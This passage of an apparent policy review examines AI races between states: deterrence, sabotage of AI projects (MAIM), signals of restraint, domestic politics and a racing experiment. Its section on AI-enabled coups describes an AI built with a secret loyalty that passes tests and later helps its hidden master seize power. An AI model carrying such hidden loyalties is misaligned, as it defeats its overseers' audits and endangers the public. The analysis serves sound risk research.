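During a takeoff, research would speed up but diplomacy might not, so more power would shift between rounds of bargaining. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research completely and speed it up tenfold, fitting a decade of AI development into a year. If two governments need a year to negotiate an agreement, a shift in power that they might have adjusted to over ten rounds would happen within one.

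States usually keep their promises to each other because they expect to deal with each other again and can retaliate if a promise is broken. A state that gained control over all its rivals would not have to fear retaliation, so a laggard can't rely on the leader's promises of restraint. The laggard has to act while it still can, and the dangerous moment may therefore come before the leader has built anything that would let it dominate.

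Rapid progress would also make it harder to judge who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had broken into its computer systems. Two governments could then go to war because each expected to win.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether speed is itself the problem. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell what their rivals have and so assume the worst. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could see one another's test results, computing power and other signs of progress.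 AGI might then help them predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed leads competitors to cut corners and leaves governments no time to understand a crisis. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before any leader can intervene. He adds that the rules and habits that kept the Cold War fairly stable took years to develop, whereas the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months.

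Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports speed. Greater openness would reduce the risk of war caused by private information, but it would not solve the commitment problem. A government that can see exactly how fast its rival is pulling ahead may have a stronger reason to attack than one that is unsure. Kreps concedes that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy, so a real race could be both fast and opaque.

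### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, which means that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker's cities. AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers, or stop missiles in flight, would take that capability away. Hendrycks and colleagues call this advantage a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue its rivals in other ways, such as by wrecking their power grids, but leave their nuclear deterrents intact.

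Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any state could escape nuclear retaliation. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by much stronger states. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the outcome, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Economic growth from AI would make a state stronger in a conventional war, but it might not make the state willing to accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

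A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one weapon survives is still about 63%. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI would struggle to give its government a reliable estimate of the odds of success.

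The defender can also adapt. Fearon suggests more decoys, stricter separation of nuclear command systems from outside networks, and missiles that change course at random. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory instead. Fearon accepts that these efforts to restore deterrence could set off a risky arms race.

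Fearon's argument is strongest where an attack depends on physical equipment that somebody has to build, deploy and trust, and weaker against a superintelligence whose methods nobody can foresee. He argues that threats without limits are useless for making policy, and admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable.

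Deterrence could become less stable even if Fearon is right about the technology. The leading state has reason to hold back if it can't be sure of destroying every enemy weapon, but the lagging state may be frightened because it can't be sure that its own weapons would survive. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

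Conventional war might change more. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, but he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. Widespread hacking might also discourage war a little, because a general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems has less confidence in any complicated plan.

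### Why a race could lead to war, and why it might not

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in an AI race: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new. Efforts to reduce one risk can increase the others. For example, a state that speeds up to avoid being overtaken gives its rival more reason to attack and leaves itself less time to make its AI safe.

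Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because the United States could use part of the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not attack while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. In terms of bargaining theory, the plan does not account for what China, the declining state, might do before the shift in power is complete.

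A race could also cause a war that neither side planned. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Weaker states that were losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, where a crisis could escalate to war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project.

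Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But governments might take the risk if they saw clear signs that a rival's AI was improving itself at an explosive rate, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

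Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but it also weakens the case for precautions. If governments suddenly came to believe in it, they would understand little about the situation when they had to decide whether to attack.

A state has a further motive to attack if it fears that a rival will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state either way, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may harm everyone if it doesn't.

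### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues derive from this argument a system of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to gain dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this already describes the situation between the major powers.

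They set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- Espionage comes first. Intelligence agencies read developers' internal messages and learn what a project is doing.
- In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers corrupt training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
- Overt cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
- Physical attacks destroy the data centres or power plants.
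- In broader hostilities, states threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal depends on attack being easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees would remain a danger after it opened.

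MAIM would also reduce the incentive to race if it worked. A competitor gains little from cutting back on safety to take the lead if its rivals will then disable its project. But the threat of attack also gives a developer reason to hide its progress, or to hurry through the period in which an attack could still stop it.

A state can't sabotage a dangerous project unless it knows the project exists. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Brundage points out in Kreps and colleagues that knowing where the chips are is not enough. A state may secretly control computers in another country, and the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Better algorithms can also improve an AI without any new hardware, so the most worrying advance might not be visible to satellites.

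Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might examine code on site and report only whether a project complied, so that no human inspector would learn the project's secrets. They call this idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and it could examine only the sites it was allowed to enter.

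It is also unclear how much progress should trigger an attack. Suppose a state thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of working and a 5% chance of starting a war as bad as being dominated. Sabotage is then worthwhile, roughly, if the state thinks it otherwise has more than a 10% chance of being dominated. If it put the chance of war at 20%, that threshold would rise to 40%. A developer cannot see these estimates, so it doesn't know which step will provoke an attack.

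Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another and to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. However, they say that setting thresholds is one of the problems with no clean solution. AI development also has few natural thresholds, because AI takes over research gradually. Even METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably have less evidence.

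Escalation is perhaps the most serious danger. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states develop better cyberattacks so that they can stop a project without bombing it, and build data centres far from cities in case of physical attacks, which they think are probably unnecessary. Better cyberattacks help only if they can stop a well-defended project for long enough to matter, which Rendall and colleagues consider uncertain. If a state has threatened to stop a project and its cyberattacks fail, it must either let the project continue or escalate.

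Secrecy makes an attack less provocative but also less of a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would help disguise sabotage. But sabotage will not deter developers who mistake it for an ordinary bug. A state could make its general willingness to attack known and keep its methods secret, though its rivals would then have to take its abilities on trust. A victim who cannot identify the culprit may also retaliate against the wrong country. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes the related point that threats of retaliation lose force if attackers can stay hidden.

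States that fear sabotage will probably want to protect themselves. Mueller lists three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: making attacks likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals reassurance or rewards. Stronger and better-hidden data centres would make attacks more likely to fail, but they would undermine MAIM, which needs every project to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Such an agreement would need some of the trust and verification that MAIM was meant to make less necessary.

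Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI will accept inspections to avoid being sabotaged. On that reading, MAIM would pressure states into an agreement, and peace would depend mostly on that agreement.

### Whether a leader can promise restraint

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that they don't need to attack. In the earlier example, the declining state keeps the peace even against an all-powerful rival if it receives the whole prize now and a guaranteed 22% of it in every later period. The rising state would gladly offer that to avoid a war, but it would have difficulty making the guarantee believable.

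In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might show restraint, which they define as deciding not to threaten the survival of other countries even if powerful AI would make it easy. They argue that this policy would serve American interests, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging even for the winner. The policy would also need to cover the use of AI built by private companies, because rivals may not distinguish those companies from the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the successes of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as signs of American state power.

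A promise is more credible if an insincere government would lose a lot by making or breaking it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, and the table shows why each might fail.

| Signal | How the United States would pay | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It makes a public promise and loses its reputation if it breaks it | The loss may be small compared with the gains from dominance |
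| Sunk costs | It pays at once, whatever it does later | An aggressive government would also pay, to gain time |
| Installment costs | It pays in the future, whatever it does | It owes the same amount whether or not it keeps its promise |
| Reducible costs | It pays at once and gets something back by keeping its promise | Even a very large sum might seem trivial to a dominant state |

Patell and Guest call the main obstacle the power shift problem. Penalties that restrain a government today may do little to restrain one with overwhelming power. Foreign governments might be unable to punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest find reducible costs among the more promising signals because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit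 them if it broke its promise, but governments have little experience with such arrangements.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change. Its leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance, or people who never made the promise may replace them.

A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would be to make domination impossible. Developers might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them against other countries, even if ordered to by a government. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret systems without the safeguard. A safe system might still invent technology that the military could use for conquest, or help to build a successor that would not refuse. A safeguard that carried over to every later system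 could also be dangerous, because it would make mistakes in an AI's goals harder to correct.

Patell and Guest conclude that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then obtain it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate others. The combined chance of domination is 12.5%, above the 10% at which sabotage was worthwhile in the earlier example. If American assurances reduced the last of the three chances to 30%, the combined chance would fall to 7.5%, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile.

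Even weak signals could therefore help if together they reduced a rival's fear enough to keep it from attacking. Patell and Guest suggest combining regular diplomacy with adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. If the rival expects to catch up, the assurances might not need to last forever. But they concern only what the United States would do with AI that it controls, so they would not reassure a government that fears an American AI accident, which would want evidence that the AI is safe.

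## Theory of domestic politics: how instability can speed or slow a race

An agreement to hold back lasts only as long as both governments want to keep it. Patell and Guest feared that an American promise of restraint could pass to people who never made it, and the same could happen to a Chinese promise. Theories of domestic politics explain how a fallen government, an angry public or a weakened regulator would change the pressure to race. They can show whether a disruption would raise or lower that pressure and what would reverse the change, but not how large the change would be, because political scientists developed most of these theories to explain wars and trade agreements, and nobody has measured the effects in an AI race.

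### Agreements between governments that may fall

Suppose two states agree to pace their AI development. In each period, each state either holds back or races in secret. A period is the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond. Each state gets R if both hold back and P if both race. A state that races while the other holds back gets T. T is larger than R, which is larger than P, so this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each state can threaten to race forever if the other cheats, so that a cheater would get T once and P in every later period. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, show that this threat deters cheating if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is the weight a government gives the next period relative to the current one.

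Now add a chance q, in each period, that one of the governments falls and its successor races, after which both states race for good. Restraint then holds if

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This extension is a textbook illustration that does not appear in McGillivray and Smith's article, and its numbers do not come from data on AI. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 for two firms that can bid high or low for contracts. With those payoffs and δ = 0.9, restraint survives if q is no more than about 0.44. If the reward for cheating doubles to T = 10, the limit falls to about 0.14. If both governments are equally likely to give way to a successor who races, and the two risks are independent, the limit for each government is about 0.25 when T = 5 and about 0.07 when T = 10.

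A government that cheats gains for one period but gives up the benefits of future restraint. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the governments expect restraint to last at least (T − P)/(R − P) periods, with later periods counting for less. That minimum is two periods when T = 5 and four and a half when T = 10.

A takeoff would probably raise T, because a state that cheats for three months before its rival responds gains more when AI progresses faster. Political uncertainty that an agreement could survive at today's pace might therefore end it during a takeoff. The example with T = 10 also assumes that the cheated state's payoff is below −4. Otherwise the two states would do better by taking turns cheating than by keeping the agreement.

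### When a change of government helps

Turnover has the opposite effect if the likely successor favours restraint. If a government has a 25% chance of falling in each period, the agreement with T = 10 survives as long as no more than about 54% of its possible successors would race. If the two states are already racing, a new government may be the only way to end the race.

McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan. After the Gulf War, its Arab neighbours cut off aid for eight years because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah. Jordan's policies had hardly changed, but the change of leader gave both sides a reason to restore relations.

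But the prospect of a fresh start also reduces the penalty for cheating. Suppose that neither government would otherwise abandon the agreement, but that after any cheating there is a chance r, in each period, that a new government will restore restraint. The condition for keeping the agreement is the same as before, with r in place of q. If T = 10, cheating is therefore worthwhile when r is above 14%.

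In McGillivray and Smith's solution, foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a head of government who has cheated until that person leaves office, so voters who want cooperation back have to remove the leader. If holding office is worth B per period, a leader keeps the agreement when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + B − R). With T = 10 and B = 10, δ must be at least about 0.41, compared with 0.78 when foreign governments punish the whole country. Voters might even welcome the cheating and still vote the leader out afterwards.

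The solution works only if voters on both sides can remove their rulers without losing too much. In the example with δ = 0.9, a country must lose no more by removing its ruler than it gains from nine periods of restraint. If either ruler is secure, the conditions for cooperation are no better than before. China's rulers do not face competitive elections, so on this theory an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not get the extra protection. McGillivray and Smith also assume that a single identifiable person made the decision. If a private developer secretly broke a pacing agreement, voters might not know whether to blame the president.

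*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) presents a later version that adds noise and lets states cooperate by degrees. Cooperation by degrees is closer to pacing, since a developer can run at any speed below its maximum.

### Gambling to stay in office

A government in trouble can also make a race worse before it falls. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) studies how citizens can control a leader who knows more than they do about a foreign war. Citizens cannot tell whether the decision to fight was sensible when it was made, so they judge it by the result. This deters reckless wars, but it also gives a president who is losing a war a reason to fight on, because stopping would mean certain removal and continuing might bring enough luck to stay in office.

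An unpopular president could treat AI the same way. Suppose a crash programme to build superintelligence has a 20% chance of succeeding before the next election, and the president will win if it succeeds and lose if it fails. A president with a 90% chance of re-election would refuse the gamble, but one with a 10% chance would double their chances by accepting. A catastrophic accident would lose that president no more votes than an ordinary failure, so the danger to the country would hardly affect the decision. Company bosses who expect their board to dismiss them face a similar temptation.

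Faster AI progress would make this gamble more attractive. A president gains little from a project that will take ten years, but a takeoff might deliver results within a single term. The effect would reverse if voters feared AI more than losing the race, because a struggling president might then gamble on a dramatic agreement with a rival. It would weaken if a ruler whose gamble failed could face something worse than losing office, such as a long prison sentence.

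### Turning discontent abroad

Rulers can also try to distract the public through diversionary conflict, starting a dispute with a foreign state so that citizens will rally behind the government and forget their complaints. *Principal-Agent Problems*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, describes the underlying conflict of interest, in which a war may benefit the people who start it even if it harms their country.

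An AI race gives a government a quarrel with a foreign rival without the immediate losses of a war. A government facing strikes or a corruption scandal could present AI development as a national struggle, accuse its critics of helping the enemy and refuse foreign inspectors. The public would then see a greater advantage in winning, and a later government would find it harder to compromise.

The tactic might fail if people blamed AI itself for their troubles. A promise to beat China at AI would offer little comfort to workers who had lost their jobs to AI, and attacking domestic AI companies might win the government more votes. A foreign rival that recognized the tactic could also avoid provoking the government, leaving it no dispute to exploit.

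### Regulators without staff

Safety rules depend on people who can inspect a model, understand the results and order a delay. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how repeated crises could cause an agency to lose these people. Each emergency uses up reserve funds and takes analysts away from prevention. Specialists resign because their work keeps getting interrupted, and eventually the agency can no longer plan ahead even if politicians ask it to.

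In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These figures illustrate the argument but aren't measurements, and the paper concerns a world that already has AGI. The staffing mechanism is more believable than the dates, since it requires only a shortage of money and experts.

Losing inspectors would speed up a race by making it easier to skip precautions unnoticed. In the long races that Han and colleagues modelled, the chance of detection strongly affected whether players acted safely. Sahoo suggests giving prevention its own budget, which crisis managers could not draw on. But a weakened state can also slow developers down. If the office that approves power lines or data centres loses its staff, construction may stop.

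### Rivals who see an opportunity

Foreign rivals may exploit a government's troubles by cheating on an agreement. A state in turmoil may take longer to notice the cheating or to agree on a response, and the cheating state earns T in each period until the response comes. If the response takes k periods, the condition for restraint becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With δ = 0.9, no risk of turnover and T = 10, an agreement holds if the response takes two periods but not if it takes three. With T = 5, it holds for a response time of up to six periods.

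A change of government can also raise the risk of war. In Wolford (2007), *The Turnover Trap*, successive rulers of a state differ in how willing they are to fight, and foreign governments cannot observe this willingness. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, add that newcomers have reason to bluff to build a reputation for toughness. The foreign rival is tempted to force concessions from a newcomer who may be weak, as Licht explained to Binghamton University. Neither side wants a war, but both take steps that make one more likely. This happens only when there is real doubt about the newcomer's resolve and the two sides expect to deal with each other again, so some changes of government are much safer than others.

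An AI race between two great powers could meet both conditions. A new president might boast of being willing to race whatever the consequences, and the rival might test the claim by breaking a minor part of a pacing agreement. A new president whose views were already well known would have less room to bluff.

Expecting a rival's government to change can also discourage war. PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* summarizes research on states that keep the peace by arming themselves, which is expensive. If the rival may soon have a new government, the expense may not last, so peace looks better than if the expense were permanent. In an AI race, the same reasoning would make sabotage or preventive war less attractive. It would not necessarily slow the race, because the state would still be paying to keep up while it waited for the rival's government to change.

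### Lost money, power and people

Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money and electricity and a small number of highly skilled people. Unrest in a country can reduce its supply of all three, as investors sell, power stations stop running and researchers emigrate. This slows the country's developers, whatever its government wants.

*The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, an essay by the AI policy writer Leicht, describes how a war between the United States and China might slow the race. The Pentagon would look for weapons it could use immediately, the government would turn to a war economy, and scarce electricity might go to other industries. This depends on general-purpose AI being of little immediate use in the fighting. If commanders thought the next model could help them win, they would give developers more electricity and money, and the war would speed up the race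 instead.

Losses in one country may be gains in another. Emigrating researchers take their knowledge with them, and investors who leave one developer can buy shares in a foreign competitor. The race as a whole slows only if the lost resources are hard to move, as a power station is, or if the instability affects all the main competitors.

### Public backlash

An accident or a wave of job losses could turn voters against AI. Leicht compares AI with nuclear power, whose growth stalled in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident and slowed in the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, even though both governments had strong military and economic reasons to want the technology. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of accidents, since American utilities had begun cancelling reactors years before Three Mile Island. But it suggests that superpower rivalry does not always override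 public fear.

People who stand to lose from a technology can block it even without an accident. Leicht's example is the American longshoremen's union, which defeated plans to automate ports even though other countries already had automated ports. He expects AI to threaten a larger, richer and more visible group that includes many young professionals. They would have more political influence than dockworkers, though they are more scattered and less unionized.

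Leicht thinks AI companies made themselves more vulnerable to a backlash by allying with the American right. When the Democrats return to power, they may want to undo whatever the Republicans did, including their support for building AI. He warns that the result might be vengeful regulation that has little to do with the actual risks. Such rules could slow every American developer without making any model much safer.

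A backlash in one country does not restrain developers in another, so if it stops only the leader, it can turn a large lead into a close race. A government may also respond to public anger by helping displaced workers while leaving AI research alone, in which case the backlash would not slow the race. Leicht recommends giving threatened groups real influence and compensation, and argues that people who want fast deployment should favour this too.

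### Vetoes and distracted rulers

Veto players are people or institutions whose consent a government needs before it can change policy, such as a second chamber of parliament, a court or a coalition partner. The more veto players there are, and the more they disagree, the harder it is to launch a huge state AI project. Instability can create more of them when a government loses its majority and has to bargain with small parties.

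Veto players protect whatever policy is already in place. Deadlock therefore slows a race that needs new public money or legal powers. But if private developers are already racing with few legal restrictions and need neither, deadlock prolongs the race because parliament cannot pass a safety law.

The same is true of rulers who are too busy at home to race. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026) draws on evidence from ancient China and emphasizes that even strong successors face constraints at home when they first take power. A new president who is still filling posts and fighting off challengers may have no time for a crash programme. But developers don't need the president's attention to train their next model, and a distracted president may also fail to notice when one of them ought to stop.

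### When one competitor collapses

A crisis that badly weakens one state may give the lead to another. The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why this can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose state A has a capability of 0.8 and state B has 0.5, and each would regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster. The leader's safety level then equals its lead in capability. The table shows what happens if political turmoil reduces A's capability.

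| A's capability after the crisis | Leader and lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no crisis) | A, by 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | A, by 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | B, by 0.3 | 70% |
| 0 | B, by 0.5 | 50% |

Moderate turmoil in the leading state (A) is the most dangerous case because it makes the race with the laggard (B) close. Severe turmoil gives B a lead as large as the one A had, so the risk is the same but the winner changes. If A collapses completely, the risk falls, and if A leaves the race with no third state to replace it, B has no reason to skimp on safety. Turmoil in B is safer because it only lengthens A's lead.

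These figures depend on the model's assumption that the leader knows its rival's strength. In practice, B might not know how badly the crisis had damaged A's secret projects. It might hurry to secure its lead before A could recover, or fear that hackers would steal A's models while nobody was guarding them.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Most coups need many helpers. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders, officials have to keep working, and technicians have to keep broadcasters and power stations running. Any of them can refuse, which helps protect against coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work.

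They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state or company boss replaces soldiers and staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
- Somebody who helps to build the AI gives it a secret loyalty. The AI passes ordinary tests, spreads through the government and the armed forces, and later helps its hidden master take over.
- A few people at the leading developer have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

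The plotters might therefore be a president, generals or company executives. Elections and a free press would offer less protection than they do now, because a ruler who no longer depends on human workers and soldiers has less to fear from strikes and mutinies.

Racing could weaken the checks against all three routes. An army that fears falling behind may deploy AI before anyone has tested whom the AI obeys. Secrecy protects a project from foreign spies, but it also keeps out the legislators and auditors who might discover a plot. A developer that pulls far ahead gains the sole access that the third route requires.

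This complicates some remedies for racing, because a large lead and a merger of rival teams both tend to make a race safer but would also put the best AI in fewer hands. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the strongest systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly proposes spreading data centres and key parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. These measures make it harder to seize power, though wider access to AI may also mean more competitors.

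A successful coup could slow the race or speed it up. A ruler who controlled every domestic developer could order them all to slow down. But foreign governments would have less reason to trust a ruler whom nobody could remove, and a ruler who expected to die if overthrown might accept great risks to stay ahead. The attempt itself could be dangerous if rival factions fought over data centres or rushed to build more powerful AI than each other.

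The argument depends on AI that can replace people across most of a state, including in physical work. Plotters would need someone to manufacture and deliver robots or weapons, and an AI's secret loyalty would have to survive retraining and inspection by people looking for it. The secret and exclusive routes would be easier early on if a takeoff gave a few insiders much better AI before the rest of the government understood what it could do.

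### Fear in countries without advanced AI

Countries outside the race can also destabilize it. Leicht argues that many governments would see a takeoff as a contest they were bound to lose. The leading states already limit chip exports, and he expects them to guard their best models and military systems as well. Other countries might then fear for their economies, security and way of life.

He expects some of these governments to seek protection by submitting to an AI power. Others might turn to sabotage, tariffs or war, especially if an old enemy was about to receive AI from a powerful ally. He cites Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing military strength, and Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967. Citizens who lost faith in their governments might bring them down, or migrate in large numbers to countries with advanced AI.

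Leicht adds that reaching superintelligence quickly would not remove this danger. Terrorists or desperate governments could damage supply chains before the benefits of superintelligence arrived, and broken institutions would struggle to distribute those benefits. He wants the leading states to publish a believable plan for sharing AI while others still have time to trust it.

His essay supports its warnings with historical comparisons, but he does not estimate how likely any of them is to come true. They also depend on a long sequence of events, since people must believe that AI threatens them, their governments must fail to reassure them, and their anger must reach the countries where developers work. However, the chip supply chain runs through few places, so instability in one small country could matter a great deal.

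### Why politics may change less than expected

Institutions often survive a change of leader. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) compared changes of ruler with arms orders around the world and found no evidence that countries with a new ruler order fewer weapons from their previous suppliers. He had expected a drop because new rulers tend to change foreign policy. Weapons are expensive and need years of maintenance, which may tie a new government to its predecessor's choices. Data centres and long-term chip contracts could similarly tie a new government to an existing AI programme. This continuity would reduce the danger from turnover, but it would also make it harder to stop a race by winning an election.

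Voters, courts and civil servants may also adapt to a crisis. A government that loses a vote can resign without bringing down the state, and a regulator that loses staff can hire more. This ability to adapt depends partly on having enough time, and institutions would have less time during a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools that help governments deliberate. These might make up for some of the lost time if officials adopted them early enough.

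Slow diffusion of AI may give societies more time to adapt. A company can own an excellent AI system and still need years to change its procedures, satisfy its insurers and persuade its staff. The longshoremen's victory supports this view as well as Leicht's. If AI replaces workers over decades, governments can retrain them and voters can correct mistakes, which makes sudden mass unrest less likely.

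The race could stay fast even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. Developers can use AI in their own research long before hospitals, ports and ministries adopt it. A takeoff could begin inside a few companies while daily life hardly changed, with little unrest to interrupt it and little public pressure for safety rules.

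## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Theories about races rest on assumptions about how competitors react to each other, and researchers have tried to observe those reactions in two ways. In an experiment, volunteers play a simplified race for money under rules the researchers control. In a simulation game, experts or officials play governments and AI developers in a crisis. Experiments can show whether changing a rule changes behaviour, and simulation games can show which reasons for racing or holding back people find compelling. Neither can show how often races happen or end badly, because the designers decide in advance that there will be a race and what the prize will be.

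### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a game much like the one Han and colleagues had modelled. Two players each acted as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

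Players also earned a few points in each round. If both played safe, each got 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each got 2. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. An unsafe move therefore earned more points in each round, whatever the rival did.

At the end of the race, only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk.

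These rules give players a strong incentive to cut corners a little. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 points plus half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who makes one unsafe move while the other stays safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points. The rival can respond with an unsafe move too, which exposes both players to an avoidable risk.

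### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players in both groups made unsafe moves about 56% of the time, and the gamble they had chosen barely predicted how they would play. The first prediction may have failed partly because the maximum risk had little effect on the payoff. A single unsafe move against a safe rival is worth about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 points when it is 90%.

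After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members made unsafe moves 64% of the time (one figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference from the other groups). The difference between this group and each of the others is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. The researchers ran the groups one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, so the difference in unsafe moves may partly reflect who took part.

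### Following a rival and falling behind

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, using logistic regression to estimate how each circumstance changed the odds of an unsafe move. Such a search can suggest hypotheses, but some of the patterns it finds may be due to chance.

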